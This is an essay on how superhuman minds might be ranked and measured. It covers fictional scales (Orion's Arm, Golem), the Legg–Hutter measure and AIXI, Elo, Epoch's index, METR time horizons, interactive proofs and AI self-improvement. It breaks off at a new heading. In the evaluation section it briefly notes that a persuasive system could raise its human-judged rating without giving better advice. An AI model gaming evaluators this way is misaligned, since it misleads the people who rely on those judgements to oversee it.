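Vinge's zones rank places by the most intelligent mind that can exist there, so even the Transcend could contain a bacterium. Golem's ladder ranks minds by how they work, so two minds in the same place can be on different levels. Vinge's arrangement is convenient for a novelist because most of the story can take place where nobody is too intelligent for a human author to portray.

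The novel also includes the Tines, a species in which group size determines the kind of mind. A single Tine is a somewhat dog-like animal with very limited intelligence. A pack of about four to eight shares its thoughts through sound and forms one person. Adding members helps only up to a point, because much larger groups lose this unity.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels also have vastly superhuman AIs, called Minds, which run spaceships and artificial worlds, but Banks didn't sort them into numbered levels.

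### The seven levels of Orion's Arm

Orion's Arm is a science-fiction setting that volunteers have been writing together online since the early 2000s. They present it as an encyclopedia from about ten thousand years in the future, so its discoveries, theorems and historical events are all invented. They took the word "toposophy" from Lem and use it for the study of how minds can grow.

The main scale has seven toposophic levels, from S0 to S6, with a different kind of thought at each. The fictional details in this table come from *Singularity Levels* and *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities*, both by Orion's Arm.

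| Level | Typical hardware | Thinking speed compared with a human | How these minds think |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: humans and similar AI systems | A brain or a small computer | About the same | One conscious line of thought at a time |
| S1: transapients | Often fits in a human-sized body | Thousands of times | Many conscious lines of thought, with full awareness of all of them |
| S2: high transapients | A large machine | Millions of times | Layers of thought that monitor and rewrite other layers |
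| S3: the highest transapients | A computer the size of a moon | Billions of times | Like a group, but with one clear personality |
| S4: lesser archailects, or AI gods | Several moons or a giant planet | Trillions of times | Nobody below this level can describe it |
| S5: great archailects | Many giant planets and some computers built around stars | Thousands of trillions of times | Not described |
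| S6: the greatest archailects | Thousands of such computers | No speed given, but "intelligence" 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ times human | Able to understand anything that has meaning |

The lower levels have concrete examples. An S1 mind can solve a calculus problem without paying attention to it, much as a person walks without thinking about individual muscles. An S2 mind can describe the taste of apple pie exactly to another S2 mind that has never encountered an apple. From S4 upwards, the descriptions consist mostly of larger numbers. This fits the premise that humans can't understand such minds, but it would also happen if the writers had run out of ideas.

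The fictional experts disagree about whether even the first barrier marks a difference in kind. Some think S1 minds have much the same structure as human ones, with far more of it working in parallel. The setting also treats sudden human insights as brief glimpses of S1 thinking. If so, an S1 mind might do all the time what people do occasionally. Other experts point to important differences in structure.

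The S number is supposed to measure creative problem-solving and several other qualities. *Singularity Levels* describes it as "super-exponential/logarithmic" and allows fractional levels such as 1.1 and 1.2, but gives no formula. The scale is therefore only ordinal, so a mind at 1.2 ranks above a mind at 1.1 but need not be twice as far past the first barrier.

### Barriers and ascension

In Orion's Arm, Good's loop of self-improvement works only up to a point. A mind can add memory, skills or processors, and each improvement makes the next one easier, so its growth accelerates. Eventually it reaches a toposophic barrier, beyond which a mind of a given design can still add capacity but doesn't think any better.

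Suppose a mind's first four upgrades raise its score on some scale by 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. This would look like an intelligence explosion. But if the next gains are 4, 2, 1, a half and so on, the total gain never reaches 23 points. The early gains are the same whether or not there is a barrier ahead, so we can't tell from them alone if there is one.

In the setting, an AI called Borodin has conjectured that every mind above a certain basic standard has a barrier somewhere, but nobody has proved it. For a long time, researchers also don't know whether any level exists beyond S1. In the year 1593 of the setting's calendar, they design an AI with a slightly higher barrier than usual. The AI is useless, but it shows that a different design can have a different limit, and others cross the second barrier 25 years later.

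An S1 mind can't upgrade itself to S2, because its basic structure has reached its limit. It has to build a new S2 mind that includes its memories and some of its patterns of thought. This is called an ascension, and usually very little of the old mind remains. Goals that were crucial to the old mind may become unstable or irrelevant in its successor. Some people in the setting think ascension is more like reincarnation than becoming a god.

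A mind that ascends may lose its old goals, which is a serious drawback if it wanted to ascend for a purpose. For example, if an AI seeks more intelligence so that it can protect a forest, its successor might be able to protect the forest easily but no longer care about trees. The fictional AI GAIA did keep its purpose, with bad results for Earth's other inhabitants, and the toposophy article attributes this to single-mindedness and perhaps luck. Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Scales* also mentions modifications that let a mind keep its old goals when it ascends.

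According to Orion's Arm's *Singularities, Toposophy, and Singularity Levels*, for every mind that becomes an AI god, a thousand others fail, become dangerous or disappear. For each of those, another thousand never leave their original level. Taken literally, these figures mean that about one mind in a million becomes an AI god, or about one in a thousand of those that get far enough to succeed or fail.

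Like Golem, the setting's experts believe that minds below a barrier can't answer most questions about it. But they have approximate methods for locating barriers, and once they understand a particular barrier well, they can use known methods to help others cross it. The first mind across takes the greatest risk, and later minds can learn from the first. Golem has no such guide, because it learns no more from Honest Annie's statements than from its own guesses.

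### Ordering minds by what is obvious in retrospect

Orion's Arm orders its levels by a relation called "inclusive retrospective obviousness". The name comes without a definition, but it suggests one. An idea is obvious in retrospect to a mind that can see why it is right once somebody points it out. Many people who can't solve a riddle understand the answer when they hear it, but a dog never does. One mind would then rank above another if it could see the point of every idea the other could, and of some more.

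This rule needs no unit of intelligence and no zero. But it may fail to put all minds in a single order. Suppose there are six ideas:

| Mind | Ideas it can see the point of |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

B and C both rank above A, and D ranks above all of them. But neither B nor C ranks above the other, because B misses idea 6 and C misses ideas 4 and 5. Counting ideas would put B ahead of C, but only by treating all ideas as equally important. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial order.

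The setting's experts haven't solved three problems about the shape of this ordering. The Uniqueness Problem is whether every way past a barrier leads to an equivalent kind of mind. If not, a mind of kind A might be able to become either kind B or kind C, and its choice would be irreversible. The fictional researchers have found minds that aren't equivalent only below the first two barriers, but most expect to find such differences higher up too.

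The Convergence Problem is whether minds that have taken different routes can later reach the same higher level, as B and C might both become D. In the fiction, minds descended from humans turned out to be equivalent at S2 to those descended from one family of AI systems, but researchers have failed to find the same equivalence between that family and a closely related one.

The Finitude Problem is whether a mind could go on ascending forever or would eventually reach a highest possible kind of mind. There might be several highest kinds if the routes of ascent never meet.

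These problems affect what a level number means. If every barrier leads to only one kind of mind, S4 refers to that kind. If the routes divide and never meet again, two S4 minds have each crossed four barriers but may be no easier to rank than B and C. Golem would say that the routes divide, since it counts two exits from the first zone and at least three from the next. It also expects a great division somewhere above the twelfth zone, between compact minds that keep climbing and "nonlocal" ones, some perhaps spread over thousands of light years.

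Orion's Arm describes its S levels as a simplification for human readers, since a single number leaves out a great deal. In the setting, an accurate picture of the possible minds would need a graph with at least several thousand axes.

### What the hardware figures measure

Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Level and Brain Size* gives invented figures for the hardware of typical minds at the first four levels. Dividing these figures gives the ratios between levels and the values per kilogram.

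| Level | Operations per second | Times the level below | Mass in kilograms | Operations per second per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 (human brain) | 10¹⁸ | – | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| S1 | 1.56 × 10²² | 15,600 | 55 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| S2 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 327,000 | 4,031 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| S3 | 2.97 × 10³⁸ | 58 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The steps are unequal, at about 4.2, 5.5 and 10.8 powers of ten, whereas each type on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale is exactly ten powers of ten above the one below. The S numbers alone are therefore not enough to calculate how much more computing power one mind has than another.

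The last column shows that an S3 mind does only about a sixteenth as much computing per kilogram as a human brain. Its power comes from its mass, which is about a tenth of the Moon's. The comparison with S2 is rough, because the S2 figure leaves out the structure that supports the processors, but an S3 mind would still be much less efficient than the S1 mind.

The article gives inconsistent figures for an S3 mind's memory, 1.64 × 10⁵⁵ bits in one place and 1.64 × 10⁴⁵ in another. The smaller figure fits the article's statement that copying the whole mind at 5.12 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second would take nearly nine hours. With the larger figure, copying would take about ten million years.

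The setting's several ways of comparing an S3 mind with a human produce very different results. Its hardware is about 3 × 10²⁰ times as powerful as a human's. It thinks billions of times as fast, and the part of its intelligence that humans can recognise is perhaps 10¹¹ times theirs. The writers explain the difference by saying that the rest of the hardware is used for kinds of thinking with no human equivalent, which nobody at the human level in the setting could check.

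In Orion's Arm, more hardware or speed alone doesn't raise a mind to a higher level. The most powerful S0 machines perform 10²⁰ operations per second, a hundred times as many as a human brain. A mind with the working memory of 15,000 people isn't necessarily S1, although the typical S1 mind has only slightly more hardware than 15,000 human brains. The toposophy article points out that an insect's brain running a thousand times faster still couldn't understand complex mathematics, much as Vinge argued about a dog.

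More advanced hardware can also run a mind of the same level in a smaller space. In the setting, S1 technology can fit a human-level mind into one cubic centimetre. Minds that reach a new level by their own efforts usually start with much weaker hardware than they later build. The large computers in the table are therefore partly a result of reaching a level, and a mind doesn't need all of that hardware to get there.

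### Two rival scales

*Toposophic Scales* lists several other systems that people in the setting use. One is named after the fictional scholar Anedra Forad and has five grades, from 0 to 4. The simplified version of another, the TRHN system, has nine grades, from 0 to 8.

| Minds | Main scale | Forad | TRHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Below S0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans | S0 | 1 | 0 |
| Transapients | S1 | 2 | 1 |
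| High transapients | S2 | 2 | 2 |
| The highest transapients | S3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lesser archailects | S4 | 3 | 4 |
| Great archailects | S5 | 4 | 5 |
| The greatest archailects | S6 | 4 | Probably 6 to 8 |

Some of the differences between the scales are only in numbering, such as calling humans 1 instead of 0. But Forad puts S1 and S2 in the same grade, although on the main scale an S2 mind is as far beyond an S1 mind as an S1 mind is beyond a human. TRHN grades S1 and S2 separately and puts humans in the same grade as animals. It also seems to divide S6 minds into several grades.

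If the barriers between minds were sharp, one would expect every scale to have a line at each of them. The simplest explanation within the fiction for the lines missing from Forad's scale is that Forad merged some levels for convenience. But the people who use these scales would have trouble checking whether a line is in the right place. In the setting, no mind can know the exact level of an archailect above it, and archailects tend not to reveal their levels when asked. Humans can observe an archailect's size and some of what it can do, but for the rest they have to trust what other higher minds tell them.

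### Above S6

Nobody in Orion's Arm has found a mind above S6, and the fictional experts disagree about why. *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese, 2011) describes some of their theories. One group believes S6 is the highest level possible. Another thinks today's archailects have taken a route that leads no higher, so new ones would have to ascend differently. A third thinks S7 minds are possible but always insane, and that they destroy the civilisations that produce them.

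In 2024 another contributor added a more basic doubt to the article, that the scale may become arbitrary or meaningless above S6. A mind above that level may extend over millions of stars, and two such minds may have so little in common that putting them on the same level would not be useful. They might also think in artificial universes, where nobody at a lower level could detect it.

The Orion's Arm essay *The Great Toposophic Filter*, attributed to the fictional philosopher Aksyaja N'stet, discusses why no S7 or S8 minds have been seen. Such a mind would use enough power to fall between Kardashev's Type II and Type III, so it should be easy to see. Intelligent life has had billions of years to develop in the galaxy, and several extinct civilisations had begun to climb the levels. N'stet accepts that the next barrier may be extremely hard to cross, but thinks somebody would have crossed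 it by now. N'stet concludes that minds which attempt it either die or become too strange for anyone to recognise.

The second possibility weakens the argument because, if a higher mind could be unrecognisable, its absence from the sky is no longer good evidence that it doesn't exist. N'stet insists that people can notice a mind without understanding its intentions. For example, someone on a planet would notice if an archailect used up the light of the sun.

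Golem takes the opposite view, that no observer can recognize something completely unfamiliar as the work of intelligence. In its final lecture, it suggests that astronomers have already seen the effects of higher minds and mistaken them for violent natural events. If Golem is right, people could have a complete record of what such a mind did and still not know that it was there.

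## Can intelligence above the human level be measured?

Lem's Golem claims that only a higher mind can judge another mind's growth. A mathematical definition might avoid this problem, since a formula can cover minds nobody has met. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Almost any game, exam or job can take this form. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

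The Legg–Hutter score adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
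- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, on a fixed computer called the reference machine.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but then gives 58. An agent that bets on the simpler rule will sometimes lose, but it gains on average if simpler environments have more weight.

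The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which isn't the same as how hard it is. An environment might have very complicated rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### Two agents and three games

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, each with two buttons, A and B. The second and third are adapted from Legg and Hutter.

- In the constant game, pressing A in round $k$ pays $2^{-k}$, which is a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. B pays nothing.
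- In the alternation game, the agent earns $2^{-k}$ whenever it presses a different button from the round before. The first press pays nothing.
- In the slide game, A means resting at the bottom of a playground slide, which pays only $2^{-k-4}$. B means climbing, which pays nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns $2^{-k}$ whichever button it presses.

One agent, the Stayer, presses the same button again after a reward and switches after getting nothing. The other, the Alternator, always alternates between buttons A and B. Both start with A.

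In the alternation game, the Stayer earns nothing for its first A, so it switches to B and earns a quarter. It then stays with B, earns nothing, switches back to A and earns a sixteenth. Its total is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

In the slide game, the Stayer gets a tiny reward for resting and never tries anything else. The program lengths in this table are invented:

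| Game | K in bits | Weight | Stayer's reward | Alternator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Alternation | 5 | 1/32 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Slide | 7 | 1/128 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.136 | 0.101 |

The Stayer does worse in two of the three games but has the higher overall score, because the constant game has four times the weight of the next one. For a similar reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards. Deep Blue plays only chess, which is complex and so has little weight.

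### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It starts with every environment in $E$ as a candidate, weighted as in the formula. After each observation, it reweights the candidates by how well they predicted what happened. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

In the world of three games, the ideal agent would press A first, because the constant game has the most weight and A gives a reward there. It can then identify the game from the result, since the reward is a half in the constant game, zero in alternation and a thirty-second in the slide. From then on it plays perfectly. Its rewards in those three games are 1, 0.5 and 0.198, for a score of 0.142. A specialist can still beat the ideal agent in a single game. Someone who already knew about the slide would have climbed at once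 and earned a third instead of 0.198.

The book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point about cars. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would have to learn about roads from scratch, while an ordinary self-driving system starts with extensive knowledge of Earth. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data.

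The scale has no natural threshold at the human level, because nothing in the formula refers to people. A typical adult would have some score between zero and AIXI's, but nobody knows what it is or whether it is closer to the bottom or the top. Anyone marking a threshold for superintelligence on the scale would still have to choose a comparison class and a margin above it.

### A score that nobody can calculate

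No program can calculate $K$ for every environment. To show that a program is the shortest, an examiner would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining which will stop. Finding a short program therefore gives only an upper limit on $K$.

A test can still approximate the score by sampling. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs for a simple machine, ran the agent in the environment that each program produced, and averaged its rewards. Short programs turn up more often than long ones in a random sample, so the sampling applies the weights without anyone having to calculate $K$.

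José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more flexible test in 2010. They replaced $K$ with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. Their test gets harder when the subject does well and easier when it does badly, and the examiner can stop at any moment and get a rough score. In principle, it can test a child, a chimpanzee or a machine far more intelligent than any human. In 2011, they and their colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the two did about equally well. Since Q-learning is not as intelligent as a person, the simplified test must have failed to measure most of what makes people intelligent.

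### A score that depends on the machine

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Legg and Hutter pointed out that any universal computer can run a program written for another if it first loads a translator, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to $K$. They expected that number to be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight halves with each bit added to $K$, so a 10-bit difference can change the weight by a factor of 1,024.

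Two bits are enough to change the winner in the example, even though neither agent changes. Suppose another machine has a built-in instruction for alternating, so that the alternation game takes 3 bits and the constant game takes 5. The Stayer's score then falls to 0.073 and the Alternator's to 0.085.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this effect can be arbitrarily large. They designed reference machines on which an agent built like AIXI would behave stupidly by the standard of an ordinary machine. One design, the "dogmatic prior", takes any rule of behaviour, such as always pressing A, and assigns very short programs to worlds where breaking the rule brings zero reward forever. AIXI then gives those worlds a lot of weight. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it will stick to the rule as long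 as its expected rewards don't fall too close to zero, so it never tries pressing B and never learns that doing so is harmless.

Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse, that almost any computable behaviour comes close to the maximum score on a suitable machine. Hutter had earlier argued for AIXI by proving that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. He and Leike weakened this argument by showing that the same is true of every agent.

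Defenders of the score can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine, since ordinary programming languages have no built-in hells. This probably deals with the extreme cases, but many reasonable machines still give different rankings in close ones, like the Stayer and the Alternator. Some comparisons don't depend on the machine. If one agent gets at least as much reward as another in every environment, and more in some, it has the higher score whatever the weights are. That gives a partial order, much like the one behind the levels in Orion's Arm.

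*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. Without the razor, the sum needs another justification for giving simple environments more weight.

### Ratings without a ceiling

Practical tests avoid these problems by covering much less. A percentile can't rank anything above the best human, but the Elo rating used in chess can, because it depends only on who beats whom. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

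$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of 200 points has an expected score of 76 per cent. Suppose one program plays as well as the world champion, a second scores 76 per cent against the first, a third scores 76 per cent against the second, and so on up to a sixth. The sixth program's rating is 1,000 points above the champion's. The champion could expect about one draw in 160 games against it and could not tell it from the fifth program by playing them both, but the difference would be clear from games between the two programs.

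Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882, in 2014, is the human record. The best programs are rated around 3,600 on lists where programs play one another. These ratings aren't strictly comparable, since programs and top humans rarely meet in serious games. The scale may also have an upper limit, though nobody knows where it is. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two programs that never make a losing mistake will draw every game against each other, and their ratings won't distinguish them.

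Elo works above the human level because the rules of chess decide who has won. It measures nothing except chess.

### Joining many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI applies a similar idea to general ability. In its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), AI models compete against benchmarks instead of one another. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model of capability $C$ should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

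on a benchmark of difficulty $D$. The slope $\alpha$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of nearly equal ability. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models link the tests.

Epoch AI's own example has two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Its figures are in the first two rows, and the formula gives the other two:

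| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 176 | 92% | 99.8% |

Going from 140 to 150 on the index adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI, while going from 166 to 176 adds about one. A benchmark that most models have nearly solved can't be used to rank the best models, so the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

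The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and no score marks the human level. In the autumn of 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166. Such shifts are normal, because new results also change the estimates for old models. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

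A single overall score doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between fields. Lee gave Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are. A high rank doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

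Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, and that a small step on a benchmark can reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. This seems true of the index, because someone could stretch the top of the scale, change the formula to match, and predict the same benchmark scores. The data therefore support the order of the models much better than the distances between them.

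### Tasks that take people a week

METR measures models in units of human working time, a method its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

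The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

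By 2026, METR's test was almost too easy for the models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR 2026). When a model solves almost every task, there are too few failures to determine the upper end of the curve. Understanding AI reported in April that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

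METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, and would go from 40 hours to a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in twenty months.

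The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours.

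Hours are a ratio scale for measuring human time, but not for measuring difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with those companies reported for their own research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

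The method is hard to apply above the human level because a task has a length only if some person can do it, or if someone can guess how long a person would take. METR already has to guess this time for tasks at which nobody succeeded, but a task beyond all human ability has no human completion time to guess.

### How a weak examiner can check a strong prover

An examiner doesn't always need to be as able as the candidate. For example, a colour-blind woman can test a friend's claim that a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her, are different. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who couldn't see the difference would have to guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so after twenty correct answers she can be confident that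 her friend can see a difference that she can't.

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The examiner, or verifier, can do only a modest amount of computing but can make random choices. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and may lie.

The same trick works for questions that would take the examiner longer than the age of the universe to answer alone. Suppose the question is how many ways there are to set three switches, $x$, $y$ and $z$, so that $x$ or $y$ is on, and $y$ is off or $z$ is on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the formula

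$$(x + y - xy)(1 - y + yz)$$

equals 1 when a setting meets both conditions and 0 when it doesn't. The answer is the sum of this formula over all eight settings.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 4.
2. The examiner asks for the sum with $x$ left as an unknown. The prover sends $2x + 1$. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 1 and 3, which add up to 4, as they should.
3. The examiner picks a random value for $x$, say 5. The prover must now defend the claim that the sum is 11 when $x = 5$.
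4. The prover sends the sum with $y$ left as an unknown, $4y^2 - 13y + 10$. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 10 and 1, which add up to 11. The examiner picks $y = 3$, which gives 7.
5. The prover sends $14 - 21z$. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 14 and −7, which add up to 7. The examiner picks $z = 2$, which gives −28.
6. The examiner puts 5, 3 and 2 into the original formula and gets $-7 \times 4 = -28$. The claim stands.

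Values such as 5, which a switch can't be set to, are there to catch a lying prover. A prover who claimed that the sum was 5 would have to send a false expression in the second step, such as $3x + 1$. This agrees with the true expression only at $x = 0$. For any other value, the prover has a new false claim to defend, and so on until the last step, where the examiner does the calculation alone. Real versions draw the random values from an enormous range, so a lying prover is almost always caught.

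With three switches, the examiner could have counted. A hundred switches have about $10^{30}$ settings, but the examiner still needs only a hundred rounds.

In 1990, Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers an examiner with modest computing power can check by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the next player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, played on a board of any size.

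An examiner could use such problems to rank provers far above any human. A prover that can handle a hundred switches is stronger at this kind of problem than one that fails at sixty. But the method works only for questions with an exact mathematical form, and most of what people want from an intelligent adviser doesn't have one.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematicians can check a proof without talking to the prover if it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

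Reading the proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. A version posted five days later has 76,000 lines and would take less than a month at the same speed, though presumably nobody could understand it that quickly. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, as he described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

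People therefore knew the proof was correct before anyone could have read it. They still had to confirm that its final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than following the argument.

The certificate is weaker as a measurement of intelligence. It shows that Alpöge and Claude together did what mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. It doesn't separate their contributions, although Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It also can't show whether the proof came from deep insight or from an enormous amount of routine work, because a checker accepts any valid proof, whether elegant or clumsy.

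### The Evaluation Problem

No software can check a foreign policy or a research plan the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of judging such work the Evaluation Problem.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The most likely explanation is that current models are weak at these tasks. But the staff might also have rejected a good evaluation if it was too subtle for them to appreciate.

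Ratings by human judges are limited by the judges' ability, even when they are calculated with Elo's formula. When people vote for the better of two essays, the rating measures what impresses the voters. If both writers are far better than the voters, their ratings may reflect little more than charm. A system that has learned to persuade could raise its rating without giving better advice.

A weaker mind can sometimes grade a stronger one by its results. A patient can recover without understanding the treatment, and a forecast eventually comes true or doesn't. But this kind of grading is often very slow. Suppose one adviser is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no decisions and another on 55 per cent. To be reasonably sure which is better, an examiner would need to see each of them make about 780 decisions. If a government tested both on one major decision a month, that would take 65 years.

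## When does AI research done by AI begin to accelerate itself?

A company can often judge AI research quickly, because it can measure whether a new training method makes a model cheaper to train. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason AI may take over AI research before most other work. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI. But the research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so progress accelerates only if each round of improvements speeds up research more than the added difficulty slows it down.

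### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has three steps: people will build AI, AI will lead to AI+ (more intelligent than any human), and AI+ will lead to AI++ (superintelligence). The last step depends on his proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the cleverest human scores 100 on an invented intelligence scale, and that human designs a machine that scores 110. If the machine is also 10 per cent better at design, it can build one that scores 121, and so on. AI++ is at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The eighth machine would reach it if the distance is measured as a difference in scores (199 points), and the forty-ninth would if it is measured as a ratio (10,000 points). If design ability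 does not rise in proportion to intelligence, each gain can be smaller than the last and the series can stall.

Chalmers thought the premise was, if anything, too cautious. His example was Turing, who was not vastly more able than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. However, Turing worked when computing was new, and someone equally gifted who started today would find Turing's discoveries already made and the remaining ones harder.

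An AI system can also become more intelligent without getting better at improving intelligence. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of methods by which AI agents improve themselves, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can keep producing better agents while its procedure for improving them stays fixed. Similarly, a school's pupils can get better marks every year without anyone there getting better at teaching.

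Chalmers's premise also leaves out time. If each machine took twice as long to design as the last, the forty-ninth would never arrive in practice, even if the proportionality held exactly.

### The returns to research

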